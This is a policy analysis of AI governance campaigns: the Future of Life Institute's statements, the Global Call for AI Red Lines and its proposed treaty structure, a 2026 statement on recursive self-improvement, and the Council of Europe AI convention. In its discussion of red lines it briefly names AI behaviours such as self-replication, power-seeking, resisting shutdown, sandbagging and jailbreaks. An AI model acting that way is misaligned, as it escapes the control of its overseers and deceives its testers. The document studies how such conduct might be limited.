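Every additional clause gives somebody a reason not to sign, and as Ball put it, any practical version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had refused to sign the 2023 pause letter, calling it deeply flawed, but signed the 2025 statement. So did MIRI's Nate Soares, who would have worded it differently. Bannon and Rice can both oppose superintelligence without agreeing on whether an international agency should inspect American data centres.

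The blogger Scott Alexander defended the statement's vagueness. He argued that the purpose of such a statement is to create common knowledge, so that people who are privately worried learn that many others are too, and that the others also know this. Detailed plans can follow. Tegmark argued by comparison that people were right to oppose child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". But governments did eventually need a definition. The first international convention on child labour, in 1919, set a minimum age of 14 for industrial work. Superintelligence has no obvious criterion that is as easy to check as age.

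Royal support, a mass petition and two more years of public anxiety about AI probably contributed to the large number of signatures, along with the statement's brevity. Because the statement is so vague, the signatures show little about what the signatories would accept. A senator could not infer from them how many would support MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, or any treaty.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

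The institute's next major text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), was much longer, with 33 principles on subjects from superintelligence to chatbots that form emotional attachments with children. According to Hardin's press release of 4 March, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), a coalition of unions, religious groups, conservatives and progressives drafted the declaration in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans.

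The principles were more detailed than the statement and drew more reservations. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American trade-union federation, endorsed the "spirit" of the principles and their five headings, then added eight policies of its own. The Project Liberty Institute signed but said that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work. By a later count, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed. These numbers can't be compared with the statement's 134,015, because only organisations and prominent individuals were invited to sign the principles.

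The declaration repeats the prohibition on superintelligence, but scientists now have to agree that it "can" be done safely, not that it "will" be. This condition is easier to meet, which may have made the text easier for developers to sign. The signatories include Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, which had announced its own superintelligence team in November 2025. In another principle, the declaration opposes designing AI systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction.

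None of the declaration's principles mentions a treaty, an international body or cooperation with other countries. Most of them, such as labelling AI-generated content and criminal penalties for executives, are matters for national law. The institute was also spending up to $8 million on an advertising campaign in five American states. This domestic focus may still help the case for a treaty. The United States Senate has to approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, which normally requires support from both parties, and the coalition behind the declaration includes prominent people from each.

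The institute returned to the question of international action in September 2026, when world leaders discussed superintelligence at the UN. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. Four days later, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded to a joint statement by heads of state with a more specific demand for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. Companies already use AI in their research, so a regulator could start without defining superintelligence, but it would have to decide how much of that research AI may do.

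## The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, a coalition launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must not cross. The call leaves governments to decide what the red lines should be. A month later, a different group, the Future of Life Institute, published its statement on superintelligence, which sets no deadline.

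### The launch at the United Nations

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call at the UN General Assembly's meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. The press release *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) names three organisers: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit; The Future Society, which advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Another 20 organisations were partners.

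Three days later the organisers presented the call at an AI Safety Connect event at UN headquarters. Two co-founders of The Future Society had started the AI Safety Connect meetings earlier that year to bring governments, companies and researchers together. Ministers and senior officials from Finland, Singapore, India and South Korea also spoke, according to *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* in Communications of the ACM.

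The call has four short paragraphs, but the project took more than seven months. One organiser recalled in the comments on the launch post, *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates* (2025), that some of the team had expected to finish within ten days of the Paris AI summit that February.

More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines by its launch. They included former presidents of Colombia and Ireland, ten Nobel laureates, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the chemical weapons inspectorate. Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also signed. By mid-2026 the call listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations. The organisers ask for signatories "of significant standing or achievement" and review each one, so these totals can't be compared with those of a mass petition.

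### Was it a demand for a treaty?

The signatories urge governments to reach "an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026, "ensuring they are operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The original wording probably included the word "political". On launch day The Verge, in *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*, quoted a request for an "international political agreement". An article promoting the campaign on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, used the same phrase. The press release, however, already left out "political".

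The word "political" was gone from the English text within about three days, when CoinGeek quoted the closing sentence in full without it. On 9 October, *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (Pillay, 2025) still described the goal as an international political agreement. The French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* (Global Call for AI Red Lines), still contained the phrase "accord politique international" in July 2026.

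A political agreement normally creates no legal duties, while an international agreement may or may not be a treaty. Dropping "political" therefore allowed for a treaty without demanding one. The campaign's explanatory notes are clearer, suggesting that by the end of 2026 the UN General Assembly could pass a resolution welcoming the red lines and "inviting negotiations", or a group of ministers could launch talks on a binding treaty. The organisers eventually aimed for a treaty, but by the deadline they wanted a political commitment to start negotiating one.

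The end-of-2026 deadline is hard to reconcile with the demand for robust enforcement. If the deadline applies to enforcement too, governments had 15 months to write the rules and set up a system to enforce them, whereas just negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention took 12 years. The Standard's *Scientists urge global AI red lines as leaders gather at UN* interpreted the call this way, reporting that the signatories wanted red lines "in place" by the end of 2026. On a more generous reading, governments only had to agree by then that enforcement would follow.

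### Ten examples without an endorsement

The examples of red lines in news reports came from the explanatory notes. The organisers warn that these notes may not reflect every signatory's views, and that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". By mid-2026 the notes had ten examples, six about how people use AI and four about what AI systems do.

| Type | Subject | What would be prohibited | Precedent given in the list |
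| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use | Nuclear weapons | Giving AI launch authority or critical command decisions | An agreement between the United States and China |
| Use | Autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear accountability | None |
| Use | Surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance | A UNESCO recommendation |
| Use | Impersonation | Systems that deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human | None |
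| Use | Children | Generating sexual abuse material, or manipulating minors | None |
| Use | Persuasion | Manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts | None |
| Behaviour | Cyberattack | Uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure | None |
| Behaviour | Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help people develop them | The biological and chemical weapons conventions |
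| Behaviour | Self-replication | Systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation | A consensus of Chinese and American scientists |
| Behaviour | Shutdown | Systems that people cannot immediately switch off after losing control of them | The Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018 |

Some of the precedents are weaker than they look. The 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese leaders covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the organisers' example includes other critical command decisions, perhaps even judging whether an attack is under way. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation against mass surveillance, but it has no legal force. China supported it and runs one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems, so governments evidently either disagree about what "mass surveillance" means or don't feel bound by it.

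The notes also mention a dispute from early 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the American Department of War. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then urged their companies to uphold the same limits. The organisers present this as a sign of progress. The dispute shows that some developers and many of their staff support such red lines, but a government that won't accept these limits in a contract seems unlikely to accept them in a treaty.

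### Proving that a system will not cross a line

Whether a red line covers a use or a behaviour affects who has to comply. The article on the OECD's website gives surveillance as an example. A red line on use allows a system to be capable of tracking people in public, but bans anyone from deploying it for that. A red line on behaviour requires the developer to build the system so that it won't track people even when a user tells it to, and so that it resists "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

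The article's proposed rules on behaviour are much more demanding because developers would have to prove compliance before deployment. The reasoning is that fines and criminal penalties can deter some harms but are useless after an irreversible loss of control. Developers can prove compliance in advance only if the rules define behaviour precisely enough to test. The article suggests starting with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them.

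This works better for some behaviours than for others. Self-replication involves identifiable actions, but "power-seeking" is harder to define because a system might acquire more computing power just to finish a user's task. The World Economic Forum (2025) raised a similar problem with banning advice about weapons of mass destruction. Whether advice is effective depends on the user's intentions and existing knowledge, so the same answer could be harmless when given to a student and useful to someone with a laboratory.

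According to the article, even with a perfect definition, the developers of today's language models probably could not prove that their systems would stay within it. Nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough to give such a guarantee, and the models learn by imitating people, who do many of the things on the list. Average failure rates are also a poor guide because attackers search for prompts that cause failures. Even without attackers, a chatbot that answered a billion messages a day and failed once in a million would cross the line a thousand times daily.

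Negotiators would need to set a standard of proof for each red line, because a thousand false claims to be human might be tolerable but a single usable recipe for a pandemic virus would not be. The article gives no figures for these standards. It compares AI to nuclear power, where operators must show that the probability of failure is extremely low before they start a plant, and argues that the required level of safety should not depend on what developers can currently achieve.

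Taken literally, this would turn a list of narrow prohibitions into something close to a halt. Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre, told reporters at the launch that companies "can comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe". He denied that this would sacrifice the economic benefits, since medical diagnosis doesn't require AGI. But general-purpose chatbots already on sale would presumably fail the same test. A government that signed up to a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons could unknowingly commit itself to withdrawing its most successful technology companies' main products. Diplomats would probably notice this during negotiations and ask for a weaker standard of proof.

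### Three pillars and three levels of enforcement

The organisers are more definite about the structure of a future treaty. They propose three pillars: a clear list of prohibitions, "robust, auditable verification mechanisms", and an independent body, set up by the parties, to oversee implementation. These pillars correspond to two of the questions in the clause test, what is forbidden and who checks.

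Enforcement would work at three levels. The treaty would harmonise the rules, so companies could not escape them by moving to a laxer country. National governments would put the rules into domestic law, license advanced systems, require safety audits and impose severe penalties. An international technical body modelled on the IAEA would write standard auditing procedures and independently check that systems from any company or country complied. According to the notes, the existing network of national AI safety institutes could help with this.

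A company that broke the rules would therefore face punishment at home. The plan does not cover a government that breaks the rules itself or protects a company that does. This case is harder because several of the examples, such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, are things that governments do. Niki Iliadis, who works on global AI governance at The Future Society and was one of the call's two lead organisers, told reporters that the world would eventually need an independent institution "with teeth". The IAEA has little enforcement power, since it cannot punish violations.

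CeSIA has continued to promote the comparison. In a 2026 newsletter, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, it acknowledged the obvious differences between nuclear plants and data centres but argued that some of the inspection methods could transfer. It suggested that an AI agency could also set common red lines, instead of relying on voluntary principles that companies would abandon or ignore. CeSIA also welcomed a statement by 145 professors in Germany calling for binding safety rules and an international agreement.

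The organisers say little about how the parties would change the list. A short, fixed list is easier to ratify, but the notes have changed as the technology and the campaign developed. The cyberattack example now has detailed conditions about attacks by novices and AI finding software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. A treaty that included such details would need a quick way to amend them.

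### The diplomatic route

The notes describe several routes that could complement one another:

- A group of willing countries, perhaps drawn from the G7's existing work on AI, would promote red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.
- The UN's new scientific panel on AI would publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable.
- States would endorse a first set at the AI summit in India in February 2026, building on the risk thresholds that companies had promised to set at the Seoul summit.
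- The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would consult scientists, companies and civil society, and summarise the results in Geneva in July 2026.
- The General Assembly or a group of ministers would then call for treaty negotiations by the end of the year.

The plan sensibly builds on promises that companies have already made, and it doesn't depend on a single forum. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, commits the company to halt development of a model with critical cyberattack abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. But because these thresholds are voluntary, a company can set its own too high or not set one at all, which puts more careful competitors at a disadvantage. The organisers want to fix this, and a treaty could apply the same rule to every company.

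But the schedule left almost no time for disagreement. The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue were both new in September 2025, and only five months separated the summit in India from the meeting in Geneva. The United States' position was a larger obstacle. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted that the call would have little effect on governance, largely because of American opposition. It cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which criticized many international efforts for promoting "burdensome regulations".

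Some of the organisers' historical precedents support the plan better than others. At the launch they cited the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 as proof that rivals can cooperate. A reader of the launch post pointed out that the convention had no verification and that the Soviet Union violated it. An organiser replied that this was why the call mentions enforcement and verification, and offered to look into adding a caveat. The notes now also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspectorate, a much better example.

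Another precedent, the UN Declaration on Human Cloning of 2005, shows how the campaign might fall short. States had first tried to negotiate a convention. They could not agree on whether to ban all human cloning or only cloning to produce a child, so the General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration instead, with 34 states voting against and 37 abstaining. Governments that all want red lines for AI could also fail to agree on what to include.

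The notes also cite the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, which smaller countries and campaigners achieved without the largest military powers. The "coalition of the willing" could take the same route. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban, and an AI treaty without the United States and China would not bind the countries where most leading developers work. It might still influence those developers, since they want to sell their products in the countries that join.

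### What the workshops found

After the launch, the campaign held six workshops in six months to find out which red lines might win support. The first was in New York in October 2025, and others followed in London, Singapore, Delhi and Paris. Seventy-six experts from 16 countries attended the London workshop. Participants across the series included representatives of the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO, as well as researchers from AI companies.

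According to the organisers, the same six areas of risk came up independently at every workshop:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

The organisers call this "potential convergence", and their caution is appropriate because people can agree that an area is risky without agreeing on what to prohibit. For more than a decade, diplomats have shared concerns about autonomous weapons while disagreeing about which ones to ban. The word "independently" is also doubtful, because the campaign convened the workshops and many participants had presumably seen its examples.

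Mass surveillance is missing from the six areas, although it is one of the campaign's examples and every UNESCO member supposedly supports banning it. Participants may have thought that existing human-rights law covered it, or that a ban would be too difficult to negotiate with governments that rely on surveillance. Nuclear command is also missing, at least as a separate item.

The governments listed as represented do not include the United States or China, though the campaign says researchers from frontier companies in both "the US and the East" attended. The workshops are therefore decent evidence that officials from middle-sized powers, and the experts who advise them, worry about similar things, but much weaker evidence of what the two leading AI powers would sign.

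A UNESCO network of civil-society groups and academics also set up a subgroup to refine possible red lines, and in March 2026 the OPCW published a report that began to list ways people might misuse AI to make chemical weapons. The campaign would like specialists in other fields to do the same. This seems promising, since chemical weapons inspectors know better than AI researchers what help would matter to someone trying to make a nerve agent.

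### Why the organisers left the red lines open

Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* criticized the call as vague. It described the three pillars as the only concrete part of the proposal and noted that the details left to governments were "kinda the hard part".

The organisers did not include a detailed list of red lines because they thought scientists and diplomats should define them together, and because they wanted the broadest and most influential coalition possible. Mashable noted that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who expects human-level AI soon, and Gary Marcus, who doesn't, and asked what they could all agree on. One of the two might well have declined to sign a detailed list.

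The same concern shaped the wording. When readers of the launch post complained that the call did not mention human extinction, an organiser replied that mentioning it "would have prevented most of the heads of state and organizations from signing". The text refers instead to the difficulty of keeping "meaningful human control", so people who disagree about extinction can support the same rule. Early feedback from signatories suggested that policymakers found this more concrete, and the organisers regard loss of control as the step that precedes most of the worst outcomes, including extinction.

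It is less clear that experts needed so much vagueness, since leading Chinese and Western scientists had already agreed on a list of red lines at a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to Transformer, the list covered autonomous replication, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and sandbagging, in which a system hides its abilities during tests. Many of the same people signed the Global Call, including Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* also put the burden of proof on developers and asked them and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

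The Global Call gave up this precision to attract former presidents and ministers, who may have more influence on governments than scientists do. That was probably a reasonable trade for a launch, but it lets a government endorse the call without accepting any particular limit. The notes describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, and with a deadline approaching, states would find it easiest to agree on prohibitions that require little of them. Governments could announce that AI must never launch nuclear weapons or generate child abuse images, and claim to have met the demand without restricting the development of frontier AI.

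### The 2026 statement on recursive self-improvement

On 24 September 2026, during the next General Assembly, the organisers CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect published a more specific statement that singled out one priority, limiting recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely" (AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026)). That week more than 27 heads of state and government had signed a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which said that AI should remain under human control. The three groups welcomed it and asked more governments to join. Brakel's statement for the Future of Life Institute also responded to the joint statement.

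The Global Call for AI Red Lines argues that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that AI that improves itself would widen the gap. It says institutions need years to deal with AI's other risks. Companies recognise the danger, but they "set, measure, and judge their own limits". The Call asks governments to use those limits as the basis for a common threshold that an independent party can verify.

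The 2026 statement also closes a loophole in the Global Call's example. The Call's notes would prohibit systems that significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", so a company could comply by having a manager approve each step. A commenter on the launch post argued in 2025 that a person who merely rubber-stamped the AI's decisions would hardly slow anything down. The 2026 statement would require the improvement to be safe as well as approved by a human.

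The threshold is still undefined. The same commenter listed ways AI already contributed to AI research, such as writing code, helping to design hardware and evaluating other models. A ban on all of this would affect every major developer, while a ban on fully autonomous research might take effect too late. The commenter suggested regulating capabilities instead, for instance by limiting how well AI agents may perform long real-world tasks such as running a small business. Such a limit would be easier to test from outside, but it would restrict useful products that had no role in AI research.

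The statement's three supporting measures are closer to ordinary regulation:

- **An authority with legal powers.** Governments would clarify who is liable for harm and give an independent authority the power to enforce the rules. Developers would have to show it that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, even if they use those systems only internally.
- **Access for auditors.** Independent auditors, rather than companies, would decide what to test and which incidents to investigate, and could publish what they found.
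- **Crisis management.** Companies would have to report and investigate serious incidents quickly and publicly. Governments would prepare an international response, including ways to shut systems down.

The rule on internal use is important because a company could spend months using an AI system to build its successor without releasing either. A regulator that examined only products on sale would not see this. A single country could enact most of these measures without a treaty, though the shutdown arrangements would need international cooperation.

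The statement ends with a request for governments to open negotiations "now" on international thresholds and an authority that can verify them. The organisers were still asking for this first formal step about three months before the original plan's end-of-year deadline for negotiations to begin. By 28 September, four days after publication, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed, including the Future of Life Institute and the Existential Risk Observatory. The former heads of state and Nobel laureates who had given the 2025 call much of its authority had not signed.

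## Human-rights groups and the Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It was the one binding treaty on AI that already existed when the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments in 2025 to agree on binding rules, although it had not entered into force. Human-rights groups were trying to change a text that government lawyers were already writing, so they did not have to persuade anyone to negotiate a treaty. The adopted articles show fairly precisely how far the groups succeeded.

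The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court that enforces it. Countries outside Europe can join many of its treaties, as Kazakhstan did when it acceded to the convention on cybercrime in October 2026.

The Council of Europe's (2024) AI convention requires its parties to make sure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their "lifecycle", from design to decommissioning. The preamble lists discrimination, arbitrary surveillance and censorship among the dangers. The main articles set out general principles, such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy, which each state puts into practice through its own laws. The convention has little in common with the treaties that ControlAI or MIRI proposed,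 as it contains no compute threshold and does not mention superintelligence.

### How states drafted it

The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote the convention between June 2022 and March 2024, according to a European Commission account on EU Monitor. The foreign ministers' committee that runs the organisation adopted it on 17 May 2024. Two years is fast for a treaty (the Chemical Weapons Convention took 12), probably in part because the text leaves many of the hardest choices to each government.

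Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety* lists as participants all 46 member states, the European Union, and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Australia. China was not among them. The article also describes 68 representatives of civil society, universities, industry and other international organisations as "closely involved".

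The civil society representatives in the committee were less satisfied. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, reports in *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* that on 4 July 2023 they wrote to the committee's chair and secretariat that they "deeply regret" their exclusion from the drafting group. States had also excluded participants from other parts of the Council of Europe. Both accounts can be true, because observers could attend the full committee and comment on drafts while governments negotiated the wording in a smaller group. Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the United States had asked for this arrangement because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to anyone not representing a country.

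The preamble's sentence on privacy illustrates the bargaining. The December 2023 draft in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still had several rival versions, which referred to "the right to respect for private and family life", a phrase from the European Convention on Human Rights. The adopted preamble refers to "the privacy rights of individuals" and cites the Council of Europe's 1981 data-protection convention only as an example of a possible source of such rights. The United States belongs to neither of those conventions, so it could sign the new wording without seeming to accept European privacy law.

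### The letters

The July 2023 letter called for a binding treaty covering all sectors, with a broad definition of AI and no blanket exemptions for defence or national security. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions, joined ten other groups in a similar statement. Müller wrote in *Battle in Strasbourg* that negotiators needed to hear from civil society to counter "narrow state interest" and lobbying by companies. Rights groups also wanted bans on the most harmful uses of AI and effective remedies for the people it harmed.

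By January 2024 the talks were nearly over, and the groups focused on two demands. AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), in its version of 5 March, asked states to "equally cover the public and private sectors" and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. According to the DARE network's *Open letter to Council of Europe's AI Convention negotiators*, AlgorithmWatch started the letter with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), and the body that represents international NGOs at the Council of Europe.

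AlgorithmWatch first counted more than 30 organisations behind the appeal and later over 90, along with prominent academics. Access Now and ARTICLE 19, two large groups that campaign for digital rights and free expression, signed. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, joined on 25 January, according to its *Civil society coalition calls for a comprehensive AI Convention* (2024). In Canada, a separate letter, *Open Letter Urges Government of Canada to Reject Private Sector Carve-Out*, went to five ministers, including those for industry, justice and foreign affairs.

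These letters all drew far less attention than the ones about extinction, but they were much easier for diplomats to use. They were addressed to the people writing the convention, and a negotiator could have met either of the two main demands by changing a few lines of Article 3.

| Demand | Adopted text | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A binding treaty with a broad definition of AI | Articles 1 and 2 | Met |
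| Equal coverage of companies | Article 3(1): each state chooses how to deal with companies | Weakened |
| No blanket exemption for national security | Article 3(2): states need not apply the convention | Refused, with a reminder of other human-rights law |
| No blanket exemption for defence | Article 3(4): outside the convention's scope | Refused |
| Bans on certain uses | Article 16(4): states must assess whether bans are needed | Weakened |
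| Effective remedies | Articles 14 and 15: information, safeguards and a right to complain | Mostly met, with qualifications |
| A seat in the drafting group | None; Articles 19 and 23 provide for consultation later | Refused |

### Companies

Article 3 requires a state to apply the whole convention to AI used by public authorities and by private firms acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, the state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can do this either by "applying the principles and obligations" in the main chapters to companies or by "taking other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

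Suppose a bank's AI system refuses someone a loan because of their ethnic origin. If a public authority had used the system, Article 14 would require the state to provide that person with enough information to contest the decision and an authority to complain to. When it signed, Norway declared that it would apply the main chapters to companies, so a Norwegian bank's customer would have the same protection once the convention bound Norway. Ukraine instead chose to take "other appropriate measures", so it would still have to address discriminatory lending but might decide that its existing equality law or guidance for banks was enough. If other parties disagreed, their conference could make recommendations but not overrule Ukraine.

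States can also change their declarations at any time. This lets a cautious government start with the weaker option and move to the stronger one, but a later Norwegian government could switch from the stronger option to the weaker one without leaving the convention.

The adopted text was still better for the campaigners than some of the alternatives, because it doesn't let a state ignore companies altogether. ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* describes options, discussed before adoption, that would have let states limit the treaty to public authorities. It is hard to say how much the letters contributed, since some governments probably wanted to cover companies anyway.

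The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, sided with the campaigners. It regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, and saw a potentially significant loophole. It urged states to choose full coverage of companies when they ratified. The assembly gives its opinion on draft treaties but cannot amend them.

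The European Union has since chosen full coverage. It promises to apply the convention's main chapters to companies through its AI Act, in a declaration recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. At least formally, this is what the open letter asked for. But AlgorithmWatch had complained during the talks that the AI Act itself contained "an array of loopholes for tech companies". The EU's declaration does not obviously add duties for company systems that fall outside the Act's stricter requirements.

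### National security and defence

A state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, though it may choose to. The convention does not cover defence at all.

Six months before the convention's final text, ECNL (2023) made the legal case against a blanket exemption for national security. Existing human-rights treaties, including the UN's covenant on civil and political rights, already accept national security as a reason for restricting certain rights, but they require any restriction to have a clear basis in law and to be necessary and proportionate. A government that wants an intelligence agency to read someone's messages therefore has to justify it, and ECNL saw no reason why using AI should remove that requirement.

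ECNL also expected the counterargument that the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply to the exempted activities. The adopted article is roughly consistent with that argument. It exempts national security "with the understanding" that states still comply with international law, including their human-rights obligations, and respect their own democratic institutions.

This answer is reasonable but incomplete. Intelligence agencies do not gain a right to discriminate or to spy on everyone, but people lose the protection of duties specific to AI. Article 14 requires states to document how significant systems are used, Article 16 requires them to assess and monitor the risks, and Article 26 requires an independent body to oversee compliance. A court might demand some of this under general human-rights law after a complaint, but people rarely know that an intelligence agency has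 used an algorithm on them, so they are unlikely to complain. The answer is also weaker outside Europe, because the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay have signed the AI convention but the European court has no jurisdiction over them.

Much of the convention's reach also depends on how broadly a state interprets "related to the protection of its national security interests". A police force that uses facial recognition to find shoplifters should be covered. If the same cameras also search for suspected terrorists, a government might argue that the whole system is exempt. The convention does not say who decides, and in practice the government that runs the cameras will decide first.

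States had some legal reasons for exempting national security and defence. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, and the AI Act has a similar exemption. For defence, the negotiators repeated a rule from the Council of Europe's 1949 statute, which places "matters relating to national defence" outside the organisation's work. The campaigners were therefore asking for something the Council was badly placed to provide. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN instead.

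A third exemption covers research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This makes sense for a treaty about discrimination and surveillance, since an unused system rarely harms anybody, but it would be a serious gap in a treaty about loss of control, where the danger may begin inside the developer's laboratory.

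### Bans and remedies

The convention does not prohibit any particular use of AI. Under Article 16, each state "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States do not have to impose a ban, and a government that considers its own mass surveillance compatible with those values does not have to assess the need for one. The article's main practical value is perhaps that local campaigners can cite it when they ask a government to consider a ban.

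Rights groups did better on remedies. Article 14 lists three things that states must provide:

- records about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, available to the authorities and, where appropriate, to the people affected;
- enough information for those people to contest a decision that relied on the system, and in some cases its use;
- an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

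Article 15 is more specific than most of the convention. It adds procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects someone's rights, and states must also "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine. A person can't challenge a decision without knowing that an algorithm was involved, so the right to information may matter as much as the right to complain.

States owe these remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by" their international obligations, and in a way consistent with their domestic legal systems. A country with few existing obligations therefore takes on less than one with many. This limit probably makes little difference for members of the Council of Europe, because the European Convention on Human Rights already guarantees an effective remedy.

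The groups secured promises of future participation. States must "seek to ensure" public discussion of important questions about AI, and the conference of the parties can hold public hearings. Within two years of joining, each state must also report to the conference on what it has done about AI use by both public bodies and companies. Campaigners could use those reports to compare governments, as they do under several other human-rights treaties.

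### Why states wanted a flexible text

Governments negotiated the contested wording in private and said little in public about their reasons, but the main one was fairly clearly that the Council of Europe wanted to host one of the first truly global treaties on AI, an aim Müller noted. The preamble refers to a "globally applicable legal framework". Stoyanova also argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the setting of the negotiations affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private actors.

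The United States was the most valuable potential member and one of the hardest to accommodate. The DARE network lists it among the states discussing how to limit the treaty to public authorities. American constitutional rights mostly protect people from the government, not from companies, and the country had no general federal law on private companies' use of AI. A duty to apply every article to companies would probably have required Congress to pass new laws. European courts, by contrast, have long held that a state can violate human rights by failing to protect people from private abuse.

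The campaigners replied that companies provide most AI systems and often use them too, so a treaty that was lenient towards companies would miss much of the harm. A strict treaty with few signatories might also have set a clearer standard for others to follow. But most of the largest AI companies are American, and a treaty that the United States would never consider joining could do little about what they build.

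Events since then have favoured the campaigners' argument, though not conclusively. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified, and the Trump administration's hostility to international AI regulation makes ratification unlikely for now. The EU and Norway chose to cover companies fully, though they did not have to. But Ukraine used the flexibility, and other signatories may have signed because it was available. Negotiators in 2024 also could not have known who would win the American election that November.

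### Signatures and ratifications

Nine countries and the EU signed the convention on 5 September 2024. The countries were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States. By June 2026, when Albania signed, there were 21 signatories, according to the Council of Europe (2026): 15 member states, five non-member states (the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay) and the EU. Six of the 11 non-member states that took part in the talks, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed.

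Ratification has been much slower. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament gave its consent in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council of Europe's list for November shows no further ratifications as of the 26th.

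The convention is therefore not yet in force. As Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so only Bosnia and Herzegovina counts towards the three. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. If they continue to leave the matter to the EU, the other two ratifications will have to come from the 19 non-EU members, of which 14 have signed without ratifying. The convention takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, so even if three more states had ratified in December 2026, it could not have taken effect before April 2027.

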